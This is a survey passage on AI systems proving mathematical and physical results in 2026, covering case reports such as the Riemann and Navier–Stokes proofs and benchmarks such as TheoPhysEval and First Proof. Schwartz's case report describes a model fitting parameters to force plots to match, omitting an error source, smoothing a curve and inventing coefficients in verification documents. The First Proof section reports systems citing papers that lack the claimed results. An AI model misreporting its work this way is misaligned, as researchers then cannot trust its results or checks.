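A simulation can still help to find a new law if someone compares it with a measurement. From the 1960s, John Bahcall used a computer model of the Sun's interior to calculate how many neutrinos (nearly undetectable particles) should reach Earth. Raymond Davis built a detector and found only about a third as many. For three decades, physicists were unsure whether the solar model, the detector or the theory of neutrinos was wrong. By the late 1990s, improved solar models agreed closely with measurements of the Sun's vibrations, which made an error in the solar model less likely. In 2001 and 2002, a detector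 in Canada showed that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth, which the Standard Model did not allow. Bahcall's calculation had revealed the discrepancy, but physicists needed a new detector to find out which assumption was wrong.

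## Reports of single results in mathematics and physics

Physicists took ten years to explain the behavior of Fermi's chain of springs, and meteorologists took almost thirty to routinely use Lorenz's discovery. AI systems have solved several famous problems within days or weeks. Much of the evidence about how they did it comes from case reports, in which a company, a scientist or a journalist describes how a single result came about.

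### The Jacobian conjecture

This conjecture is about maps made of polynomials. For example, one such map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second number undoes it. The Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which a map stretches areas or volumes near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture, which goes back to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, says that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

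On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that an AI model had found. The counterexample is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so nobody can work back from the result to the starting point. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge. By the next morning the counterexample had passed a check in Lean. Once such a map is found, checking it takes only one determinant and three substitutions.

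A counterexample in a given number of variables extends to any larger number, because the map can leave the extra variables unchanged. The counterexample explains little beyond that. Mathew said that anyone could check the result, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why it is true.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water flows:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

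Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, or internal friction. The left-hand side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right-hand side contains the push from pressure differences, the friction that evens out velocity differences, and an external force f such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time. Real water cannot do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations sometimes fail to describe water. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

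An internal OpenAI model proved that a blow-up can happen, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a written proof and a formal one in Lean. But the model chose the external force, f, to make the flow blow up. The institute's official wording allows this, while most experts had been studying flows without such a force. As the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof answers the prize question but leaves the more important one open. Within two weeks, three other mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

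The approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years working out how to design forces that cause a blow-up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge then worked along these lines for almost a year, relying heavily on Claude and OpenAI's models. On 7 September they released a blow-up result for a frictionless fluid (ν = 0). OpenAI announced its own result less than a day later.

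OpenAI had started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Willison (2026) quotes the company's figures in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI's agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion on all the problems they tried. Willison estimates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. The internal model's actual cost is unknown.

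Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts the two mathematicians had entered into its products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Either way, a similar problem would probably take longer than the 88 hours without a rumour that someone had solved it, because such a rumour gives others reason to spend a large budget on the problem. Since Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close, OpenAI may have brought the result forward by only weeks or months.

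The proof does not change how engineers simulate fluids. A numerical solver uses cells of finite size, so it never reaches the infinitely small scales where a blow-up occurs, and no real fluid experiences a force like the one in the proof. The main obstacle to simulating turbulence is the amount of computation required. By a standard estimate, the smallest eddies are Re^(3/4) times smaller than the largest, where Re is the Reynolds number, which rises with a flow's speed and size and falls with its viscosity. A three-dimensional grid that captures all the eddies needs about Re^(9/4) cells, and smaller cells also require shorter time steps, so the computation grows as Re³. Doubling a flow's speed therefore multiplies the computation for a full simulation by about eight, and the proof does not reduce it. At most, programmers may be able to use the blow-up as a difficult test for their solvers.

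### Seven hundred papers at once

OpenAI's October release was so large that mathematicians struggled to read it. According to 虎嗅网, some stayed up all night reading the papers, afraid that years of their own work had become pointless. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had almost flattened his field. The papers ranged from number theory to algorithms and included a faster way to multiply matrices.

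AI wrote the papers, and people outside the company had to work out what they contained. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is evidence against it, because both companies have repeatedly supported their claims with Lean proofs. He expects that understanding the proofs could take years.

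At least one result in the release led to a bigger one, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, within weeks. OpenAI had included a determinant-based argument in the style of the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with that argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

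ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4 and so on. The zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. If Riemann was right, a standard formula for the number of primes up to a trillion is off by at most about a million, out of nearly 38 billion.

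Stepanov had proved a similar statement about curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. His method uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity (x³, for example, has a triple zero at 0). A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting a triple zero three times, and this limits how many points the curve can have. The method is hard to adapt to whole numbers because multiplicity has no obvious meaning there.

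In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn highly symmetric functions of one kind into those of another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the proof, describes the rest of the argument. The chain helps to show that a certain weighted sum over primes stays below a bound throughout some very long stretches of numbers. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would push the sum above that bound, so no such zero can exist. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros on the other side.

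The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the problem, combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and steered Claude towards a similar setting for the primes. After that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge admits not having mastered large parts of the argument.

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files. The main worry with a proof this long is that the computer may have checked a slightly different theorem from the intended one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where specialists had already examined it, and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's final theorem matched it exactly. Dozens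 of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Several independent checkers then accepted that file, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, though Maier points out that that version covers only one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Mathematicians are now trying to understand the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a written version as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, then called that figure a joke. Terence Tao expects mathematicians to need a long time to digest the proof, according to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after formal publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

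On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians gathered in a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The next day, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that builds on a simplification by Sernau and an exposition by Rubinstein. The derivation starts from a bound on an average over primes, and Holtz does not prove that bound. People have therefore quickly shortened the part of the argument that specialists already found manageable, but the hardest part is still long.

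Thousands of published results had assumed that the hypothesis was true, and the proof's one immediate benefit was to make them more certain. It changed less in practice, because mathematicians were already using many of these results.

### Short formulas in theoretical physics

In physics, the best-documented cases are much smaller, and people did more of the work. One concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists predict the outcome of a gluon collision by calculating a scattering amplitude, whose squared size gives the probability of that outcome. Each gluon's spin points either along its direction of motion or against it. Physicists had long assumed that the simplest part of the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon differs in spin from the rest. In February 2026, OpenAI and physicists at four institutions showed that it is not zero when the gluons'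 directions of motion line up in a particular way.

*LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes who did what. The physicists chose the problem, using an observation from earlier research, and worked out the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand, but the formulas quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a single short formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model, a version of GPT-5.2 with additional software around it, then derived the same formula independently and proved it in about 12 hours. The formula agrees with a standard rule for building amplitudes from smaller ones, and with what theory requires when one gluon's energy approaches zero. The team has since applied the approach to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Anthropic argues that the physics paper would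 have been interesting even without the short formula, because its main result is that the amplitude is not zero.

Another case concerns cosmic strings, hypothetical thread-like defects left over from the early universe. A vibrating loop of string would emit gravitational waves, and calculating their strength at each frequency requires solving a difficult integral. An earlier attempt with AI produced only partial, approximate answers. Michael Brenner, Vincent Cohen-Addad and David Woodruff combined Google's Gemini Deep Think with a search program that checked Gemini's proposed solutions against numerical values and fed the errors back to it. The system found six ways to solve the integral, one of which uses a family of polynomials to cancel the infinities in the integrand. Gemini did most of the mathematics, though people chose the problem and built the search program.

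Giorgio Parisi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2021, and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck for ten years on a problem about jamming, the point at which a disordered collection of spheres becomes rigid. Two numbers, a and b, describe how the contact forces and the gaps between spheres are distributed near that point. Numerical calculations in 2014 had shown that a + b = 1, but nobody could prove it.

Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* recounts how the two physicists first asked Claude to reproduce the old calculations and then to explain the sum. Claude's approach was essentially right, but it had small errors that took several rounds to correct. Zamponi said they had been looking for something complicated, such as a hidden symmetry, when the answer was "right there in front of us". The proof also connects their abstract theory with a more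 concrete one from a group in Lausanne. They published the whole conversation with their paper, so others can see who contributed what, and Zamponi is now applying the approach to another sphere-packing problem. The work is a small example of the simulation loop, since a computation suggested a relation and AI helped to prove it, but it has not yet led to a better way of computing jammed packings.

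### Schwartz's account of supervising Claude

The most detailed case report comes from the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who spent the last two weeks of December 2025 guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a research paper. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. Theory predicts how often each value occurs, but the usual approximations break down at a kink in the predicted curve. The task was to correct the prediction at the kink. Schwartz chose it because it would suit a second-year graduate student and because he could find the answer himself.

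Schwartz allowed only text prompts, with no direct editing of files. Every leading model failed when Schwartz asked for the whole paper at once. Claude and two other models then helped divide the project into 102 tasks, and within three days Claude completed 65 of them and wrote a 20-page draft that looked professional.

Much of the draft was wrong. Claude adjusted parameters until its plots matched, instead of looking for the cause of the mismatch. In one plot of the uncertainties, it left out a source of error because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. It also invented coefficients in documents that were supposed to verify its formulas. The worst mistake was in the central formula, which Claude copied from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first and then needed hours to confirm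 it. After he pointed it out, Claude derived the correct formula from a single prompt.

GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Claude could not identify which standard checks to run, but it could do each one in about five minutes once Schwartz named it. A student who had to learn the check first might have needed two weeks. Most of the calculation had therefore become fast, and expert checking now limited the pace of the work.

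The final paper took two weeks, more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken three to five months without help, or one to two years with a student, and calls the gain a tenfold acceleration. Two weeks is about 6 to 11 times faster than the estimate for working alone. These estimates are one person's guess about one project, which Schwartz had picked because it was likely to work. Other physicists are using the paper, and a follow-up project is comparing its predictions with experimental data.

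Models have improved a great deal since then. According to 虎嗅网, a physicist reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken ten hours to redo a quantum-gravity calculation that originally took a year and about 500 handwritten pages. Claude also found mistakes in the original that did not affect its conclusion. Because the physicist had already solved the problem, this shows how fast Claude calculates, but not how well it can work out an approach to a new one.

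### Yang–Mills and black holes

Another Millennium problem concerns Yang–Mills theory and has two parts. The first is to prove that the theory exists, meaning that a consistent mathematical object lies behind the physicists' calculations. The second is to prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a definite mass above zero even though gluons have none. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. Physicists had known the theory for about 70 years, and mathematicians had sketched a route to a proof in the 1980s, but the calculations were too laborious for people to finish.

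OpenAI at first kept the written proof private and asked a committee led by a Nobel Prize winner to vouch for it. On 10 November the committee published Lean code that had passed the computer's checks. Its members acknowledged that they had needed AI to make sense of the code and did not fully understand the proof. The committee released the written version on 25 November. Critics object to the secrecy. They also reject the description of the result as half the Millennium problem, because the official rules exclude the weak form of existence that OpenAI proved. A Lean check cannot settle that dispute, because it is about what the theorem means.

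Claude's two results on black holes, which Anthropic announced on 17 November, have clearer limits. Neither concerns our universe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so they do not give astronomers anything to test. In one, Claude completed a calculation that physicists had set out in 2003 but found too complicated to finish. It showed that, in a theoretical universe where hot gas can turn into a black hole, the change happens abruptly. Several copies of Claude did every step separately and compared their answers. In the other, Claude used a method from sphere packing to find the exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space. Lean verified the proof.

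### Successes without a denominator

A single verified case shows that something is possible. Before July, a sceptic could reasonably have said that AI was years from settling a major conjecture. Even after the Jacobian result, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, but the Riemann proof, which was far longer, came four months later.

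A list of successes cannot show how often AI succeeds. If one company solves ten of the 1,000 open problems it tries and another solves ten of 20, both can publish ten impressive papers, but the first has a success rate of 1% and the second 50%. OpenAI's count of 300 problems solved in October has the same weakness because it omits failures.

Some reports do give partial information about failed attempts. In September OpenAI had its agents work on all six Millennium problems that were still open, plus a few others, and announced a solution to one of the six, Navier–Stokes. More than half of the tokens went to the other problems. Anthropic has published a list of failed approaches in number theory, with verdicts such as "no mechanism" and "all cancel". One of these approaches did produce a theorem, but nobody needed it. Schwartz, who now runs four or five projects at a time, says most of the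 ambitious ones fail.

People also choose problems that suit AI. Parisi and Zamponi's question had a precise statement and a known numerical answer, which made wrong proofs easier to spot. Schwartz picked a project with an established method. The Riemann hypothesis is the main exception. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. That is a good reason to think AI's ability is broad, although it is only one problem.

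Case reports also don't show how much sooner a discovery came because of AI. Navier–Stokes with a force and the Riemann hypothesis each count as one solved Millennium problem, but AI may have brought the first solution forward by a matter of weeks and the second probably by much longer. A week before the Riemann announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Those forecasts already allowed for help from AI, so the wait without it could have been even longer.

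### Settled questions and new work

A result can settle a question without giving researchers much to do next. So far, this is true of the Jacobian counterexample and the Yang–Mills proof. The Navier–Stokes result prompted new work straight away, but that work showed that the method gets no closer to the case most experts care about.

The smaller physics results have already led to new calculations, for gravitons in one case and for sphere packings in another. Their arguments are short enough for a physicist to follow, which probably helps, because researchers can reuse an argument once they understand why it works. The researchers involved had also picked problems from their own research programmes, so they could use the answers immediately. By contrast, OpenAI chose several of its targets because they were famous.

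The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger results, which are only weeks or months old. Mathematicians often value a proof of a famous conjecture mainly for its methods, and those take time to spread. The Riemann proof may be valuable in this way if people can shorten it enough to use its chain of theta lifts elsewhere.

The route from OpenAI's determinant argument to the Riemann proof suggests that people may not always have to digest one AI result before it helps with the next. The sequence took six weeks, and most specialists in the field had no part in it. But Alpöge still had to choose the goal and bring the first ideas together. When Buzzard discussed the Jacobian result in July, he said that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions of their own, and people chose the question in every case described here.

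## Controlled tests of AI on research problems

Researchers can measure how often AI succeeds and how often it fails by choosing a set of problems in advance, giving all of them to an AI system and publishing every result. Physicists and mathematicians have run several such tests since early 2025. A few other studies measure how much faster people work with AI help.

### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

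Raju and colleagues built TheoPhysEval from 50 problems contributed by specialists in 11 areas, ranging from quantum field theory to biological physics. Each problem had to come from current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. The organisers asked for the hardest problems the specialists could devise, and did not reject problems just because AI could solve them. They left out important open questions, because anyone who had solved one would want to publish the solution.

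Most contributors made their test problem by changing the conditions in a calculation they had recently published. One earlier paper, for example, studied a black string (a stretched-out relative of a black hole) in five dimensions. The test problem is to find its Page time in four dimensions, which is roughly when its radiation starts to carry information back out. To solve it, a physicist has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles points where the equations break down. Suvrat Raju, who had co-written the earlier paper, needed about a day, and other experts would have needed several.

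Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, which makes formulas hard to grade automatically. The organisers therefore supplied a value for every quantity and asked for a numerical answer. Five AI agents each attempted every problem twice, once with web search and once without. They received no hints and could run their own code both times.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Total cost with web search |
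|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers cost $2.33 per problem. The organisers at first marked it wrong on several more, but when they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. This is evidence that Astra did the calculations itself, because an agent that had obtained the experts' answers would have repeated their mistakes.

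The one problem that Astra missed gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that produces it. No agent solved it, but the intended solution relied on a play on the question's wording, so the failure is weak evidence about their ability in physics. The weaker agents made mistakes that an expert would have noticed. For example, two of them applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged to the four-dimensional black string.

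A score of 49 in a single run on 50 problems would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 89% if the problems were a random sample. They were not, because the organisers recruited people they knew and some fields offer more calculations with checkable answers than others. Some contributors had also used AI to work out their solutions, so the organisers cannot rule out that answers leaked into training data. Without web search Astra lost only three problems, two of which it wrongly declared impossible. Many of the problems depend on formulas from published papers, so Raju and colleagues conclude that the best models have memorised much of the physics literature.

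They also point out that calculations like these come late in a project. Physicists first need a theory, then a good question about it, then a way to turn that question into a calculation.

### From mostly unsolved to almost all solved

Scores on research-level physics were very low until recently. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) tested then-current models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 57 new problems ranging from undergraduate to research level, and the research-level ones remained mostly unsolved. Later that year, more than 50 physicists released CritPt, a set of 71 challenges that Epoch AI describes as modelled on entry-level research projects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1% on it, according to The Decoder. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on another benchmark, TheoPhysEval, and even the small Gemini 3.8 Flash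 scored 68%.

These tests used different problems, so their scores do not form a single trend. Easier problems probably don't explain the rise, because Raju and colleagues compared the collections and thought their own problems were more advanced on average. Part of the rise may have come from TheoPhysEval letting agents search the web and run programs for hours, which most earlier tests did not allow. Some earlier tests may also have had faulty answer keys. If a tenth of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver scores only 90%. But an implausibly large share of the answers would have to be wrong to hold a good solver down to 9%, so most of the improvement is likely to be real.

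### First Proof

The answer to a research problem in mathematics is usually a proof, which a program cannot check against an answer key. In First Proof, a project by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, experts grade the AI's proofs. The problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not yet made the solutions public.

The first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. Anyone could take part, and the organisers neither graded the answers nor verified that the AI systems had worked alone. For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. The organisers had also tried the problems on several leading models,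 giving them 30 minutes each, and they had solved none of the final ten. Thirty referees then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was correct or had only errors so minor that a specialist could fix them without another review.

The four systems together solved seven of the ten problems. The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether AI could solve it. A question about a heat equation with random noise had taken one group four to five weeks, and one system found a different proof that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT a third of his working time for about two weeks.

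Similarity to published work was a better predictor of success. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by translating a proof that the problem's contributor, Richard Schwartz of Brown University, had published in 2025. One of them followed his paper line by line in places without citing it. The systems also tended to explain routine steps in detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result.

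The third batch, in October, had ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages, and the scoring penalised wrong answers. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 in total. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Pro, had solved five in the second batch for $117. The best system in both batches was ProofCouncil, in which academics combine several models that check one another's work. It solved seven problems in the second batch and nine in the third, where it solved two more than Astra at about 50 times the cost ($1,888).

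*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the other scores. MerLean, a system based on OpenAI's models, solved four problems. Anthropic's Siege, based on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which runs on the freely available Chinese model Kimi K3, solved none. Each batch had only ten problems, and they were different each time, so a rise of two could easily be chance, but the fall in price is less likely to be.

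### Problems that nobody had solved

First Proof and TheoPhysEval use problems that somebody has already solved, so every problem has a solution of manageable length. Open problems may not have one, and AI's success rates on them are much lower.

In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that construct a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points. A separate program scores each object, and the model repeatedly modifies the best programs. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction for most problems and beat it for several. This method works only when a program can score the answer, and it can't show that no better construction exists. Later systems, including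 GPT-6 Astra, also write general proofs.

AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean, so a computer checks every success. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported in May that the system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Each Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars. If all 353 attempts cost $300 each, the total comes to about $12,000 per solution. OpenAI's internal model has since solved many more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says the model was given about 4,000 major open problems before the October release. By OpenAI's count, it fully solved 63% of the 372 problems OpenAI reported on, or about 6% of the total.

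Famous problems are unusual because many people have already failed to solve them. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled ordinary open conjectures, one from each of 200 recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first, then stronger models, ending with GPT-6 Astra Pro, tried whatever remained. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Fresh copies of the same models checked these and passed 84% of them, covering about 105 of the 200 conjectures.

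No mathematician checked those answers, and a second copy of a model may well miss the same errors as the first. Some of the counterexamples depend on careless wording. In one case the model refuted a conjecture with the trivial group, which has only one element and which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed the check were ones a specialist would try early. These results are still useful because a first attempt typically cost about a dollar, so mathematicians could test a conjecture this way before publishing it and save others from working on a statement that is false as written.

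*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics, including Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. Each model had up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. Four AI judges graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 14% of problems judged solved, but the strictest judges credited it with 9 solutions and the most generous with 15. On average, the judges thought it had solved the problem or made substantial progress in 84% of cases. Their disagreement over complete solutions is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures.

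| Test | Problems | Solved by people beforehand | Best result | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | 50 | yes | 98% | numerical answer key |
| First Proof, third batch | 10 | yes | 90% | expert referees |
| Random recent conjectures | 200 | no | about half | AI reviewer |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 | no | 14% | AI judges |
| AlphaProof Nexus, number sequences | 492 | no | 9% | Lean |
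| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | no | 2.5% | Lean |

The results in the table depend heavily on the choice of problems as well as the system. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of one collection and 14% of another. A low success rate can still produce many discoveries if attempts are cheap enough to make in large numbers. OpenAI's 6% success rate produced more than 200 complete solutions in one release. The discovery rate then depends on how many of the available problems are worth solving.

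### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers also have to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training text for a language model. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI assistant, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same assistant and time limit, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

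The main measure is the computing time the human needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the human used 40 hours and the model 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, and each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Results varied widely between the eight tasks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

Since December 2025, this ratio has doubled about every three months for the leading models. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach a good result is therefore improving faster than their ability to build on it. If a model could choose simulations as efficiently, a group could learn as much from 10 runs as it now does from 23.

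The models still had weaknesses. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule in four tasks, which is closer to normal research, where nobody supplies a score. Without the rule, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

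An AI reviewer looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted or combined published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so a task of this length may not require invention.

### Trials of how fast people work

A researcher who uses AI still has to explain the problem and check the answer, so an AI's high test score doesn't show how much faster the researcher works with it. The best way to measure AI's effect on speed is a randomized trial, which allows AI for a randomly chosen set of people or tasks. Most such trials of technical work have studied programmers.

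In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined three trials at large companies, with 4,867 software developers. Those with access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, got the opposite result in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks, and they took 19% longer when it was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

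METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and so refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The models in these trials are far weaker than current ones, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about programming today.

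Scientists usually estimate their own gains from AI, and these estimates can be too high. Programmers in METR's study thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated the benefit by a factor of about 1.5. If Matthew Schwartz's estimate of a tenfold acceleration in his physics project were wrong by the same factor, the true gain would be nearly sevenfold. An error of this size can make a small slowdown look like a speed-up, but it cannot explain a very large speed-up.

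Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of whether AI speeds up research by mathematicians or physicists. Such a trial would be difficult to run. Projects differ greatly, so it would need a large number of researchers, many of whom would refuse to give up AI for the months or years a project takes. It might be easier to follow METR's design and randomize single calculations or lemmas within a project, but that would measure only the speed of each step, not of the whole project.

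In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a study of materials scientists. According to the paper, a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order, and those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Economists took this to be a real controlled trial for a few months, but in May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Because the doubts concern the data themselves, no reanalysis can make the results reliable, and they are not evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up materials research.

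### Questions, concepts and importance

In all these tests, people chose the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things about them, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do so. Raju and colleagues can offer only their impression that agents, when asked for new physics problems, concentrated on details that a person might find uninteresting. The agents also seemed poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting question when the original one proved too hard.

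There is slightly more evidence on new concepts. Jenne and colleagues found that the models trying to settle the 200 conjectures introduced very few definitions of their own. But the models had only been told to prove or refute a statement, and most recent conjectures may not need a new concept.

Anthropic ran the closest thing to a test of whether AI can judge the importance of research. It asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which they tended to agree. It estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The company's model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test treats expert opinion as the right answer, so a model that judged better than the experts would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them. The alternative is to wait and see which results other researchers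 use, which can take decades, as it did with Lorenz's work on chaos.

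## Field-wide counts of papers and solved problems

Controlled tests measure what AI can do with problems chosen for it, but they don't show whether mathematicians and physicists establish more results each year than they used to. To find out, researchers have counted the papers, solved problems and records that whole fields produce, and looked for a change in the trend. These counts include work by people, AI or both, so nobody has to decide who deserves the credit. However, they need to be compared with reliable counts from the years before AI, which few fields have.

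### METR's search for a change in slope

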